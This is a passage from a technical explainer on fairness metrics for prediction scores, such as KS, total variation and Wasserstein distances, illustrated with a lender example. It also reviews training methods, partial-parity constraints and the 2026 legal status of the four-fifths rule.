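Because the CDF determines every selection rate, KS is also the largest gap in selection rates across all shared cutoffs. The lender's largest gap is 20 points, at cutoffs of 0.3 and 0.9. If KS is at most ε, the groups' approval rates differ by at most ε whatever shared cutoff the lender uses, so an auditor can check this tolerance without knowing the cutoff in advance.

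The guarantee extends to randomized decisions, provided that a higher score never lowers a person's chance of approval. Any such rule amounts to drawing a cutoff at random, so its gap in selection rates is an average of gaps that are each at most ε. For scores between 0 and 1, KS also limits the gap in mean scores, because that gap is at most the average gap in selection rates across cutoffs, which is at most KS. For the lender, the gap in means is 0, the average gap is 0.12 and KS is 0.2.

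### Bands of scores and total variation

KS never exceeds TV, because TV is the largest gap over all sets of scores and KS considers only sets of the form "t or less". Chzhen and Schreuder see KS as a remedy for TV's extreme sensitivity to small changes. For the interleaved scores, KS is 0.02 while TV is 1, because the two CDFs are never more than 2 percentage points apart.

A KS tolerance gives a weaker guarantee for rules that select a band of scores. The share of a group between two cutoffs is the difference between two values of its CDF, so the gap between groups in that share is the difference between two CDF gaps. It can reach 2 × KS if the CDF gaps have opposite signs. This happens when the lender sends everyone who scores 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 to manual review. Group A's CDF is 20 points lower than group B's at 0.1 and 20 points higher at 0.7, which gives the 40-point gap in review rates.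 With a KS tolerance of ε, the groups' rates of immediate approval and immediate rejection can each differ by at most ε, and their review rates can differ by at most 2ε.

The same reasoning limits how far TV can exceed KS. Let m be the number of times, going up the score scale, that the group more likely to get a given score changes. The set of scores with the largest gap in probability between the groups then has m edges. Each edge contributes a CDF gap of at most KS, so TV is at most m × KS. When m is 1, the set lies entirely on one side of a cutoff, and TV equals KS. For the lender's groups, m is 2, and their TV of 0.4 is exactly twice their KS.

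Processing that keeps scores in order, such as grouping them into low, medium and high bands, cannot raise KS, but processing that changes the order can. Suppose the lender replaces each score with its distance from 0.5, to find the applicants it is least sure about. This distance is 0.2 or less for 80% of group A and 40% of group B, so KS rises from 0.2 to 0.4. Processing can never raise KS above the TV between the two groups' original scores.

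### Pairwise, pooled and summed versions

Researchers have used KS as a tolerance in at least three ways. The simplest compares two groups directly. In *Metrizing Fairness*, Rychener, Taşkesen and Kuhn (2022) call a predictor fair at level ε if the shares of the two groups with a score of τ or less differ by at most ε for every τ. Their definition also covers other quantities, such as the prediction loss, and comparisons among people with the same outcome. In *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) define exact parity as a KS of zero between two groups and use the KS between groups to measure unfairness in their experiments.

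Agarwal and colleagues instead compare each group with the pooled distribution, and give each group its own tolerance, or slack, ε_a:

|P(f(X) ≥ z | A = a) − P(f(X) ≥ z)| ≤ ε_a for every group a and every cutoff z.

With two groups, the pooled CDF is the average of the groups' CDFs, weighted by group size, so each group's KS distance from the pool is the pairwise KS distance multiplied by the other group's share, as with TV. Chzhen and Schreuder use the sum of these distances, which for two groups equals the pairwise KS distance.

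| Version | Groups of equal size | Group A is 90% of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Group A against the pool | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Group B against the pool | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| Sum of distances from the pool | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A single slack therefore constrains a minority more tightly than a majority. Suppose both groups have a slack of 0.1. If they are equally large, the lender just passes, because its pairwise KS of 0.2 puts each group 0.1 from the pool. If group A makes up 90% of applicants, the lender fails, because group B's condition limits the pairwise KS to 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. Group A meets its condition whatever its scores are, since its distance from the pool can't exceed 0.1. An auditor who wants the pairwise KS to be at most 0.1, regardless of group sizes, can set each group's slack to 0.1 times the other group's share.

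With three or more groups, two of them can be on opposite sides of the pool. Suppose a lender approves 50% of a majority group that makes up 80% of applicants, and 60% and 40% of two minority groups that each make up 10%. The pooled rate is 50%, so each minority is 10 points from the pool, but they are 20 points from each other. A slack of ε from the pool allows two groups to be up to 2ε apart.

### The four-fifths rule

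The US *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978) contain a well-known tolerance that is a ratio instead of a difference. A group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's rate, and agencies have generally treated a lower rate as evidence of adverse impact. Rychener and colleagues describe the rule as a way of enforcing statistical parity, but it allows a relative shortfall of up to 20% and concerns the selection rates an employer actually has, not those at every possible cutoff.

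A KS tolerance guarantees the four-fifths rule only at cutoffs where selection rates are high enough. If the pairwise KS is at most ε and the higher selection rate at a cutoff is r, the lower rate is at least r − ε. The rule requires the lower rate to be at least 0.8r, which is guaranteed when r ≥ 5ε. A tolerance of 0.05 therefore guarantees the rule where the higher rate is at least 25%. An employer whose higher rate is 2% would need a tolerance of 0.004 or less. In Agarwal and colleagues' pooled version with two equally large groups, a slack of ε allows a pairwise KS of 2ε, so the higher rate must be at least 10ε.

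The lender's KS distance of 0.2 guarantees compliance with the rule only at cutoffs where everyone in one group is approved. At stricter cutoffs, whether the lender complies depends on the actual gap between the groups' approval rates.

| Cutoff | Lower rate | Higher rate | Gap | Ratio | Four-fifths rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 70% | 90% | 20 points | 0.78 | Fails |
| 0.5 | 60% | 70% | 10 points | 0.86 | Holds |
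| 0.7 | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 0.75 | Fails |
| 0.9 | 10% | 30% | 20 points | 0.33 | Fails |

The gap is the same at 0.3 and 0.9, but the ratio is much lower at 0.9. Satisfying the rule at every cutoff would be stricter than a KS tolerance of 0.2, because the gap at each cutoff would be at most a fifth of the higher rate, so never more than 20 points. The lender has a KS distance of 0.2 but fails the rule at three of its four cutoffs.

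The rule covers hiring, promotion and other employment decisions, so for a lender it is only a benchmark. The guidelines are part of disparate-impact law, under which an employer can be liable for a practice that disproportionately excludes one group, even without intending to discriminate. The rule's standing in employment law weakened on June 9, 2026, when the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on legal questions, told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) that the guidelines were unlawful and unconstitutional. Its opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), argues that liability for unequal results alone pushes employers to make decisions based on race. The opinion would keep disparate impact only as a way to detect likely intentional discrimination, and it accepts that statistics can still be evidence of intent.

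The Justice Department linked the opinion to Executive Order 14281, which had rejected much of disparate-impact liability. On July 31, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets rules for federal hiring, issued an interim rule removing references to the guidelines from its regulations. The EEOC planned to rescind the guidelines themselves. In October, the proposed rescission was under White House review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

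Title VII of the Civil Rights Act has not changed. The National Law Review noted in July that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring disparate-impact claims under it, and *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026), a legal analysis in the Daily Report, advised employers to keep monitoring for disparate impact. Employers therefore still have reason to compare selection rates, but they can't assume that federal agencies will treat a ratio of 0.8 as the threshold.

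In the opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel also regards even a racially neutral action as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. By that reasoning, an employer can calculate the KS distance between racial groups to look for discrimination, but training a hiring model to keep that distance below a tolerance could expose the employer to a discrimination claim.

### Training a predictor under a KS tolerance

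A KS tolerance is hard to enforce during training because it applies to every cutoff between 0 and 1, and there are infinitely many. Agarwal and colleagues' 2019 algorithm reduces the problem to a series of yes/no classification problems that standard software can solve.

The algorithm first rounds every score down to a grid of N evenly spaced cutoffs, such as 1/40, 2/40 and so on up to 1. A rounded score passes a cutoff exactly when it passes the next grid cutoff at or above it, so a rounded predictor that meets the tolerance at the 40 grid cutoffs meets it at every cutoff. The algorithm requires a loss between 0 and 1 that never changes by more than the prediction does. Agarwal and colleagues prove that rounding then adds at most 1/N to the loss, or 0.025 with 40 cutoffs. Half the squared error meets this requirement, and for the lender it averages about 0.087 over two equally large groups,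 so an added 0.025 would not be negligible.

A rounded score is equivalent to a list of yes/no answers to whether the person reaches 1/40, 2/40, and so on. The algorithm therefore turns each person into 40 training examples, one per cutoff, and gives each example a penalty for answering yes, equal to N times the change in loss from moving the person's score past that cutoff. If the loss is half the squared error, the penalty is z − y, where z is the cutoff and y the outcome. At a cutoff of 0.3, the penalty is −0.7 for someone who repays, so a yes reduces the loss, and 0.3 for someone who defaults. If 60% of people with certain features repay, the average penalty for a yes is z − 0.6. The total penalty is lowest when the answers are yes below 0.6 and no above it, which gives these people a score of 0.6, their actual probability of repaying.

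There is one fairness constraint for each group and cutoff, so two groups and 40 cutoffs give 80 constraints. Each limits the gap between the group's selection rate and the pooled rate to the group's slack. The algorithm gives every constraint a penalty, which changes the costs. If too many members of group B pass the cutoff of 0.9, the penalty raises the cost of a yes at 0.9 for group B and lowers it for group A. The two changes are equal in size if the groups are equally large. If group B is 10% of the population, the cost rises nine times as much for its members as it falls for everyone else.

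The algorithm then works in rounds, each time increasing the penalties on the constraints that the latest predictor violates and training a new predictor on the resulting costs. This is a game between two players, one choosing predictors to lower the total cost and the other choosing penalties to raise it. The algorithm stops when neither player could gain more than a small preset amount by switching from the average of its choices so far.

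The result is a randomised predictor, which picks at random one of the predictors from all the rounds. Randomising can give a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness, because violations in opposite directions cancel. Suppose one predictor approves 40% of group A and 20% of group B at some cutoff, while another approves 20% and 40%. Using each half the time gives both groups an approval rate of 30%.

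If the lender draws a predictor separately for each applicant, both groups face an approval rate of 30%, but two applicants with identical features can get different scores. If it draws once and uses that predictor for everyone, identical applicants get identical scores, but the groups' approval rates differ by 20 points in one direction or the other. The constraints allow this because they limit only the average over the draws.

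Agarwal and colleagues prove two guarantees that hold with high probability. The first limits how much the loss can exceed that of the best predictor of the chosen model type that meets the tolerance. This limit typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n training examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. The second limits how much each group's gap to the pool can exceed its slack. This limit shrinks as the group's own sample grows, so a group with a quarter as many people can exceed its slack by about twice as much. The bound on the number of rounds grows roughly with the square of n.

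These guarantees assume that the software finds the best classifier in every round. The classification problem has N times as many examples as the original data, which makes it slow to solve. Agarwal and colleagues therefore propose two shortcuts that keep the data at its original size. One of them replaces each round's problem with an ordinary least-squares regression on adjusted targets. They describe the shortcuts as heuristics, and the proofs do not cover them.

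### Experiments from 2019 and later methods

Agarwal and colleagues tested the algorithm on three public datasets, with a grid of 40 cutoffs.

| Dataset | Size | Predicted outcome | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 people | Whether income exceeds $50,000 | Men and women |
| Law School | 20,649 students | Grade average | White and non-white |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 US communities | Violent crimes per 100,000 people | Mostly white and other communities |

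They also drew a sample of 2,000 people from each of the first two datasets, and used half of every dataset for training and half for testing. They ran the algorithm with a range of slacks, kept the predictors with the best combinations of training loss and disparity, and measured the largest gap to the pool on the test data.

The algorithm reduced the gap considerably on all the datasets, usually with little effect on the loss. The trade-off was steeper for Communities and Crime, and Agarwal and colleagues suggest treating this as a reason to examine the data for the two kinds of community. On the two tasks with a numerical outcome, the algorithm did better than a linear model whose predictions have zero correlation with the group. This supports constraining the whole distribution, since zero correlation controls only the mean.

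On the income data, Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm did slightly worse than an earlier one that enforces equal selection rates at a single cutoff, even though the comparison measured the gap at every cutoff. The difference was statistically significant only on the full Adult dataset. Agarwal and colleagues attribute it to their shortcuts, which were much faster than solving the full classification problem and mostly gave similar trade-offs. The result also suggests that parity at one well-placed cutoff can bring two distributions closer together at other cutoffs, although nothing guarantees this.

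These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. Feng and colleagues consider the grid a key limitation because it adds approximation error and another setting to tune. Their method fits a separate predictor for each group, converts each score to a rank within the group, and learns one function that turns ranks into final scores. Ranks have the same distribution in every group, so the final scores do too, apart from estimation error. They tested the method on Communities and Crime, among other datasets, with communities grouped into four categories by predominant race and 100 random splits into training and test data. The method had a lower loss than a 2022 rival and kept KS low. To tune one version, they kept the 10% of settings with the smallest KS and chose the most accurate of those.

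Feng and colleagues' predictor is designed for exact parity and requires a person's group to score them. Agarwal and colleagues' predictor allows a tolerance and requires the group only during training, unless group is one of the features.

Rychener and colleagues raise another difficulty with training. Large models are usually trained by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the model after each small batch of data and needs estimates of the direction of improvement (the gradient) that are right on average. Such estimates are hard to get for a penalty on the distance between groups, because the penalty is not a simple average over people. Rychener and colleagues show how to get them for the maximum mean discrepancy and for a distance that adds up the squared gap between CDFs over all scores, so they prefer these distances to KS for training. An auditor can still use KS to check the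 finished predictor.

### Small tails

KS distance is not very sensitive to differences in the tails of a distribution, because two CDFs that are both close to 0% or 100% cannot differ by much. At any cutoff, the gap between two groups' selection rates is at most the higher rate. If a scholarship goes to people above a cutoff that 1% of group A and nobody in group B reaches, the gap is 1 percentage point, or 0.01. A tolerance of 0.05 allows this gap, although every scholarship goes to group A.

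The problem can be worse for errors, since the largest errors are often rare. The lender's absolute errors have a KS distance of 0.36, which comes from the smallest errors. The largest error occurs for 2% of group A and 6% of group B, a gap of only 0.04. If this were the only difference between the groups, the lender would pass a tolerance of 0.05 while making its worst errors three times as often for group B. The Anderson–Darling test that Gursoy and Kakadiaris use for error parity avoids this by giving more weight to gaps in the tails.

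### Order without distance

KS depends only on the order of scores, so rescaling them without changing their order leaves it the same. Suppose the lender reports the odds of repayment, so that 0.5 becomes 1 and 0.9 becomes 9. Every cutoff on the old scale has an equivalent on the new one that approves the same people, so KS is still 0.2. The mean scores were both 0.5, but the mean odds are about 1.9 for group A and 3.2 for group B. KS's independence from the scale is an advantage for credit scores, whose scale is a convention. A tolerance on the gap in means has to specify a scale, and a lender could choose one on which it passes.

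For the same reason, KS does not measure how far apart scores are. If everyone in group A scores 0.500 and everyone in group B scores 0.501, KS is 1, the same as if the scores were 0 and 1. This value is correct in that a cutoff of 0.501 would approve all of group B and none of group A. A lender whose cutoff is never near 0.5 can ignore this KS value, or restrict the comparison to the cutoffs it might use.

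The example is extreme because everyone in a group has the same score. As with TV, a small shift between two smooth curves gives a small KS. Chzhen and Schreuder prove more generally that groups whose scores are close together have a small KS when no narrow range of scores contains too many people.

A large KS distance is most misleading when the quantity being compared is itself the benefit or the burden. If an insurer charges everyone in one group $500 a month and everyone in the other $501, the KS distance is 1, although the second group pays only $12 more a year.

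## Wasserstein distance and parity over part of the range

The Wasserstein distance between two groups is how far scores have to move to turn one group's distribution into the other's, measured in the units of the score. For the insurer whose monthly prices differ by $1 between the groups, it is $1, while TV and KS are both 1.

TV and KS also count differences at scores where nobody makes a decision. Some recent work therefore requires exact parity, but only at certain cutoffs or above a certain score.

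### Orders 1, 2 and infinity

Like the third definition of TV, the Wasserstein distance starts from pairs of people, one from each group, drawn so that each group keeps its own distribution of scores. The order-1 distance, W₁, is the smallest average gap between paired scores over all such pairings. The order-2 distance, W₂, is the smallest root-mean-square gap, which is the square root of the average squared gap. The order-infinity distance, W∞, is the smallest possible value of the largest gap.

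Finding the best pairing is easy for scores, because they lie on a line. Wang and colleagues use the standard result that the best pairing matches people at the same rank. The distances therefore follow from the quantile functions:

- W₁ is the average of |Q_A(u) − Q_B(u)| over all ranks u from 0 to 1.
- W₂ is the square root of the average of (Q_A(u) − Q_B(u))².
- W∞ is the largest value of |Q_A(u) − Q_B(u)|.

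| Ranks | Score in group A | Score in group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 10–30% | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 30–40% | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 40–60% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 60–70% | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 70–90% | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 90–100% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

For the lender, 60% of the ranks have a gap of 0.2 and the rest have none. W₁ is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, W₂ is √(0.6 × 0.04), or about 0.155, and W∞ is 0.2.

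W₁ is also the area between the two CDFs. The lender's CDFs differ by 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 over four stretches, each 0.2 wide, so the area is again 0.12. For scores between 0 and 1, this area is the average gap in selection rates over all cutoffs, so Jiang and colleagues' measure for strong demographic parity is W₁.

The order of the Wasserstein distance matters when a few people's scores move a long way. The pairing that gave the lender's TV leaves 60% of pairs with equal scores, but 20% of pairs are 0.4 apart. Its average gap is also 0.12, so it is as good as pairing by rank for order 1. Its root-mean-square gap is 0.2 and its largest gap is 0.4, so it is worse for the other two orders, for which many small gaps are better than a few large ones.

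An example with prices shows how Wasserstein distance differs from KS distance. Suppose the base price is €500. In one case, everyone in one group pays €1 more, and in another, 1% of that group pays €1,000 more, while everyone else pays the base price.

| | Everyone pays €1 more | 1% pay €1,000 more |
|---|---|---|
| KS | 1 | 0.01 |
| W₁ | €1 | €10 |
| W₂ | €1 | €100 |
| W∞ | €1 | €1,000 |

A KS tolerance of 0.05 rules out the first case and allows the second, while a W₁ tolerance of €5 allows the first and rules out the second. W₁ suits a regulator who cares about what each group pays in total, and W∞ suits one who wants nobody to pay much more than the person at the same rank in the other group.

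### Setting the tolerance

The simplest tolerance is a limit ε on the Wasserstein distance. *Robust probabilistic inference via a constrained transport metric* (2023) calls this "demographic parity in Wasserstein metric" with bias ε, in the same form as Dwork and colleagues' definition for TV. Wang and colleagues require every pair of groups to be within ε. They also work out the most accurate predictor for each order of the distance, which the section on the cost in accuracy covers.

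*Distributionally Fair Stochastic Optimization using Wasserstein Distance* (2024) proves that, for yes/no decisions, the Wasserstein distance is equivalent to the gap in selection rates. If the lender approves 10% of group A and 30% of group B, W₁ between the decisions is 0.2. W₂ is the square root of the gap, about 0.45, so a tolerance of 0.1 on W₂ would allow a gap of only 1 percentage point.

Chzhen and Schreuder prefer a relative tolerance. They define a predictor's unfairness, U, as the weighted average of the groups' squared W₂ distances from their barycenter, the distribution that is closest to all the groups in W₂. At each rank, the barycenter's score is the weighted average of the groups' scores. With two groups of shares w and 1 − w, U equals w(1 − w) × W₂², so for the lender it is 0.25 × 0.024 = 0.006 if the groups are equally large. They require U to be at most a fraction α of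 its value for the most accurate unconstrained predictor. If the lender already uses that predictor, α = 0.5 allows a U of up to 0.003, which corresponds to a W₂ of about 0.11.

They argue that α has a clear practical meaning because it is the share of the original unfairness that remains. But an ε of €5 in Wasserstein distance is easy to understand too. The strictness of a relative tolerance also depends on the original unfairness. With α = 0.5, an insurer whose prices were originally €141 apart in W₂ could keep a distance of €100.

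### Guarantees at a cutoff

The gap between the groups' mean scores is at most W₁, which is at most W₂, which is at most W∞. A tolerance on any of the three distances therefore also limits the gap in means, whereas a tolerance on KS does so only if scores have a limited range. For the lender, the gap in means is 0, W₁ is 0.12, W₂ is 0.155 and W∞ is 0.2.

None of them limits the gap at any particular cutoff. For the two groups that score 0.500 and 0.501, all three distances are 0.001, but KS is 1. For scores between 0 and 1, a W₁ tolerance does limit how common large gaps are. If the average gap over all cutoffs is at most 1 percentage point, the gap can exceed 10 percentage points at no more than a tenth of them, though the lender's cutoff may be in that tenth.

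A Wasserstein tolerance does limit KS if the scores are not too concentrated. Suppose any range of scores of width h contains at most a share C × h of one group. If the two CDFs differ by g at some score, the gap takes a distance of at least g/C to close on one side of that score. The area between the CDFs is then at least that of a triangle with height g and width g/C, so W₁ is at least g²/(2C) and KS is at most √(2C × W₁). If all members of each group share a single score, no finite C exists and this bound does not apply.

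Chzhen and Schreuder prove a bound of this kind for any number of groups. They assume that each group's scores have a density, the smooth counterpart of the share at each score, and that it never exceeds some maximum. The sum of the groups' KS distances from the pool is then at most

(1 / smallest weight) × √(8C̄) × U^(1/4),

where the weights are those in U and C̄ is the weighted average of the groups' maximum densities. The bound can be very loose. For two equally large groups with normally distributed scores, means of 0.50 and 0.51 and a standard deviation of 0.1, it allows a KS of 0.80, while the actual KS is 0.04. The triangle argument gives 0.28. An auditor who cares about a cutoff does better to measure KS directly.

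Another limit is that pairing by rank uses only scores, so the people in a pair may have nothing else in common. Kim, Kong and colleagues (2025) show in *Fairness Through Matching* that every model satisfying exact parity implicitly matches the members of one group to the members of the other. They propose choosing the match in advance, for example by pairing people with similar features, and limiting the average gap between matched people's predictions. W₁ is the smallest average gap over all pairings, so a limit on the matched gap also limits W₁. However, the developer has to decide who counts as a good match.

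### Distances as families of utility functions

TV, KS and W₁ are all integral probability metrics. Each uses a different family of functions that turn a score into a number, and the distance is the largest gap between the two groups' averages of any function in that family.

| Distance | Family of functions | Value for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| KS | 1 up to some cutoff and 0 above it | 0.2 |
| TV | Any function with values between 0 and 1 | 0.4 |
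| W₁ | Any function that never changes by more than the score does | 0.12 |
| L² distance, the square root of the total squared gap between CDFs | Any function whose squared slope adds up to at most 1 over the range | 0.14 |

The maximum mean discrepancy, which Matsui Smola and Smola use, belongs to the same class. Rychener and colleagues let the functions for total variation range from −1 to 1, which doubles the distance.

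They interpret each function as a person's utility, meaning how much the person values each possible score. They ask the reader to imagine judging a predictor before being born, without knowing their own features, group or utility function. The predictor is fair at level ε if the two groups' average utilities differ by at most ε for every function in the family.

The lender's groups illustrate this for W₁. Suppose someone benefits from a higher score up to 0.5 but not beyond. Their average benefit is 0.42 in group A and 0.36 in group B, so they would prefer group A. Someone who benefits only from the part of a score above 0.5 would prefer group B, where the average benefit is 0.14, compared with 0.08 in group A. The gap between the groups is largest, at 0.12, for someone who benefits from a score's distance from 0.5 in either direction.

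Rychener and colleagues conclude that there is no objective reason to prefer KS, since all the distances above are zero only under exact parity and all have a utility interpretation. Their main argument for other metrics is that some are easier than KS to use in training. In their experiments, training with the squared L² distance or the squared maximum mean discrepancy gave better trade-offs between accuracy and fairness than existing methods and was sometimes orders of magnitude faster. Their training method does not cover W₁.

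The utility interpretation can still favour one distance in a particular application. Under KS, a person cares only about whether their score is above some cutoff. That is a good description of a loan applicant but a poor one of a customer who pays the predicted price. W₁ suits the customer but not the applicant, because no function in its family jumps at a cutoff.

### Areas between curves

Han and colleagues propose two fairness metrics for scores between 0 and 1. ABPC is the area between the groups' density curves, which is twice the TV. ABCC is the area between their CDFs, which is W₁. They show that both are Wasserstein distances that assign different weights to moving a score. In ABPC, any move counts as 2, however short, while in ABCC it counts as the distance moved.

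They designed these metrics to replace the gap in means and the gap in selection rates at one cutoff, usually 0.5. They object to the second because its value depends on a cutoff that people change. A college's cutoff can change from year to year with the number of places and applicants, and a doctor may lower the threshold for diagnosing a disease in a patient with a family history of it.

Their tests on the Adult income data, with race as the sensitive attribute, show how much the choice of metric can matter. They trained one ordinary neural network and one with a penalty on the gap in mean scores, and averaged the results over ten runs.

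| | Ordinary network | With penalty on the mean gap |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85.5% | 85.3% |
| Gap in mean scores | 0.200 | 0.008 |
| Gap in selection rates | 0.193 | 0.142 |
| ABCC (W₁) | 0.200 | 0.108 |
| ABPC (twice the TV) | 0.647 | 0.622 |

The penalty removed 96% of the gap in means but only 46% of the W₁ distance and 4% of the TV. In the ordinary network, W₁ equalled the gap in means because one group's scores were higher throughout the range. With the penalty, the CDFs crossed, so their differences cancelled in the mean but not in W₁.

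With more than two groups, Han and colleagues average the metric over all pairs. The average can hide one badly treated group among many similar ones. Wang and colleagues' limit applies to every pair, so it would prevent this.

### Units and outliers

Researchers disagree about whether a fairness measure should depend on the scale of the score. Han and colleagues want a metric that stays the same when the scores are transformed without losing information. ABPC meets this requirement, but ABCC does not. Chzhen and Schreuder argue that if a predictor treats groups differently, multiplying all its predictions by a large number should make the disparity worse. TV and KS do not change under this multiplication, whereas U grows with the square of the multiplier.

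Chzhen and Schreuder are right about money, since salaries that are twice as far apart are a bigger disparity. Han and colleagues' requirement makes more sense for credit scores, whose scale is a convention. If the lender reports the odds of repayment instead of the probability, W₁ rises from 0.12 to about 1.59. The share of the distance that comes from ranks 70% to 90% also rises, from a third to 84%, because a probability of 0.7 is odds of 2.3 and 0.9 is odds of 9. Anyone who sets a Wasserstein tolerance therefore also has to justify the scale.

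Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints*, object to this dependence and to the effect of outliers. Suppose a typing error adds €1 million to the price for one person in a group of 1,000. W₁ is then €1,000 and W₂ is about €31,600, while KS is 0.001. If the person really has to pay the extra amount, the distance should reflect it. If the figure is only an error in the data, W₂ and W∞ measure little else. The problem is much smaller for scores between 0 and 1, because no two scores can differ by more than 1.

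### Parity at chosen cutoffs

Charpentier and colleagues propose requiring parity only at a few points. They argue that when the disparity lies in one part of the distribution, such as the upper tail, full parity can force large changes to predictions elsewhere. Regulators also tend to use a few summary figures. Charpentier and colleagues cite the EU Pay Transparency Directive of 2023 and the UK's gender pay gap regulations of 2017, which require employers to report median and quartile statistics but not to equalize them. These rules still show which parts of a distribution regulators look at. In US lending, audits under Regulation B usually compare groups' approval and denial rates.

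The developer picks M cutoffs z₁, …, z_M and M levels ℓ₁, …, ℓ_M. The predictor f has to satisfy

P(f(X) ≤ z_m | A = a) = ℓ_m for every group a and every m.

If z is the pooled median and ℓ is 50%, half of each group scores at or below z, so both groups have the same median. Adding the pooled quartiles, with levels of 25% and 75%, puts a quarter of each group in each quarter of the scores. In a company's pay data, each pay quartile would then have the same mix of men and women as the whole company.

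The predictor that meets these constraints with the least squared error adjusts a finished model. For each person it considers a grid of possible scores y and picks the one with the lowest value of

π_a × (y − f*)² + (the sum of λ_m over all cutoffs z_m that are at least y),

where f* is the person's original score and π_a is the group's share of the population. The numbers λ_m are prices for ending up at or below each cutoff, and each group has its own. Suppose a group contains half of the population and too many of its members score 0.7 or less. A price of 0.005 at that cutoff makes it worthwhile to move anyone who scores between 0.6 and 0.7 to just above 0.7, because the squared change costs at most 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.005. Everyone else in the group keeps their score, apart from rounding to the grid. In a group with too few people below the cutoff, the price is negative and some people just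 above 0.7 move down to it.

Finding the dual variables is a convex problem, so standard methods can solve it. This requires data on people's features and groups but not their outcomes, since the constraints do not involve outcomes. If many people share an original score, the method adds a tiny random number to each score. It has to know a person's group to score them.

Charpentier and colleagues prove that, however bad the original model is, the expected violation at the chosen cutoffs is at most a constant times √(1/N) + K²/N, where N is the number of people in the data used to find the prices and K is the number of grid values. The second term makes the guarantee weak for fine grids. In their test on Communities and Crime, they used a fifth of the 1,994 communities (about 400) to find the prices, and the default grid had 201 values. K²/N is then about 100, whereas a violation can never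 exceed 1.

In that test and on simulated data, parity at a few cutoffs reduced the differences at those cutoffs and usually reduced accuracy less than matching the whole distributions did. Adding cutoffs lowered KS and increased the error. The levels also mattered. Forcing one group to match the other's quartiles could increase the error when the two groups' original scores were far apart. On the simulated data, Charpentier and colleagues measured error as the distance from the unconstrained model's predictions, not from the outcomes, so it shows how much the constraint changed the scores.

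A variant of the method avoids fixed levels and requires only that each group's CDF match the pooled CDF at the chosen cutoffs. If the developer uses every grid value as a cutoff, this becomes full parity on the grid.

### Parity in the upper tail

Some decisions concern only people with high scores. A hospital may monitor patients intensively if their predicted risk is above a threshold, and a city may give subsidised housing to the applicants it ranks highest. *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression* (Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri, 2026) requires the groups' CDFs to be equal at every score from a threshold α upwards. In one version the developer also fixes p, the share of each group that scores α or less.

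The constraint requires exact parity. Le Nhat and colleagues measure violations by the largest gap between the CDFs at scores of α or more, which is KS limited to the tail. One could set a tolerance for this gap, and they suggest approximate parity in the tails as future work. But a tolerance would bring back KS's weakness with rare benefits, such as the scholarship that only one group wins, a case that exact parity rules out.

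Their best predictor with p fixed works by rank:

- **Ranks up to p.** People keep their original score, or get α if their score was higher.
- **Ranks above p.** People get the average of the groups' scores at their rank, weighted by group size, or a value just above α if that average is lower.

Suppose two groups are equally large, α is 0.7 and p is 80%, so that the top fifth of each group gets monitored. At rank 90%, one group scores 0.85 and the other 0.75, so patients at that rank in both groups get the average, 0.80. A patient at rank 50% with a score of 0.4 keeps it. A patient at rank 75% with a score of 0.72 drops to 0.70. At rank 82%, the two groups' scores average 0.66, so patients there get a score just over 0.70 instead.

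When p is not fixed, the algorithm chooses the p that minimizes squared error. This may suit a prediction problem, but it is a poor way to choose how many patients to monitor if the hospital has a set number of beds.

Le Nhat and colleagues tested that version on Law School, Communities and Crime, and California house prices, where the two groups were the north and south of the state. They repeated each test 20 times. As they lowered α, so that the constraint covered more of the range, the squared error rose and the KS distance over all scores fell. The results ranged from those of the unadjusted model to those of full parity.

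Both methods distort scores near the threshold. In Le Nhat and colleagues' simulation, one group had a pile of scores just above α and the other had a gap just below it. In the example with a price of 0.005, a person who scores 0.61 moves to just above 0.7, past someone in the same position in the other group, while a person who scores 0.59 keeps that score. Everyone between 0.6 and 0.7 ends up with the same score, so the lender can no longer rank them. Charpentier and colleagues warn that such changes near a cutoff may create unexpected incentives.

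### When the cutoff moves

The main argument against partial parity is the one Han and colleagues make against gaps at a single cutoff. Suppose the lender uses a cutoff of 0.9 and wants to approve 20% of each group. It can raise the scores of 10% of group A from 0.7 to 0.9 and lower the scores of 10% of group B from 0.9 to 0.7. The groups' CDFs are then equal from 0.7 upwards, so the scores also satisfy parity in the tail with α = 0.7 and p = 80%.

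| Cutoff | Group A approved | Group B approved | Gap (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 90% | 70% | +20 points |
| 0.5 | 70% | 60% | +10 points |
| 0.7 | 30% | 40% | −10 points |
| 0.9 | 20% | 20% | 0 |

The gaps at the other cutoffs and the KS distance of 0.2 are unchanged. If the lender relaxes its cutoff to 0.7, the approval rates differ by 10 points, and at 0.3 they differ by 20. The change also made the mean scores unequal, at 0.52 for group A and 0.48 for group B, because it removed a gap in favour of group B that had offset the others.

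With parity in the tail, the groups' distributions match everywhere above α, so the lender can tighten its cutoff without losing parity. Parity isn't guaranteed if the lender relaxes the cutoff below α.

Parity at several cutoffs also limits how far the groups' CDFs can differ between those cutoffs. If both groups have 50% of their members at or below one cutoff and 75% at or below the next, both CDFs lie between 50% and 75% for every score in between, so they differ by at most 25 points. Equal shares at the pooled quartiles therefore guarantee a KS distance of at most 0.25, and equal shares at the nine pooled deciles guarantee at most 0.1. A company could still have the same mix of men and women in every pay quartile while nearly all of its very highest earners were men. As with the finite checklist of averages, no finite number of cutoffs guarantees full parity when scores can take infinitely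 many values.

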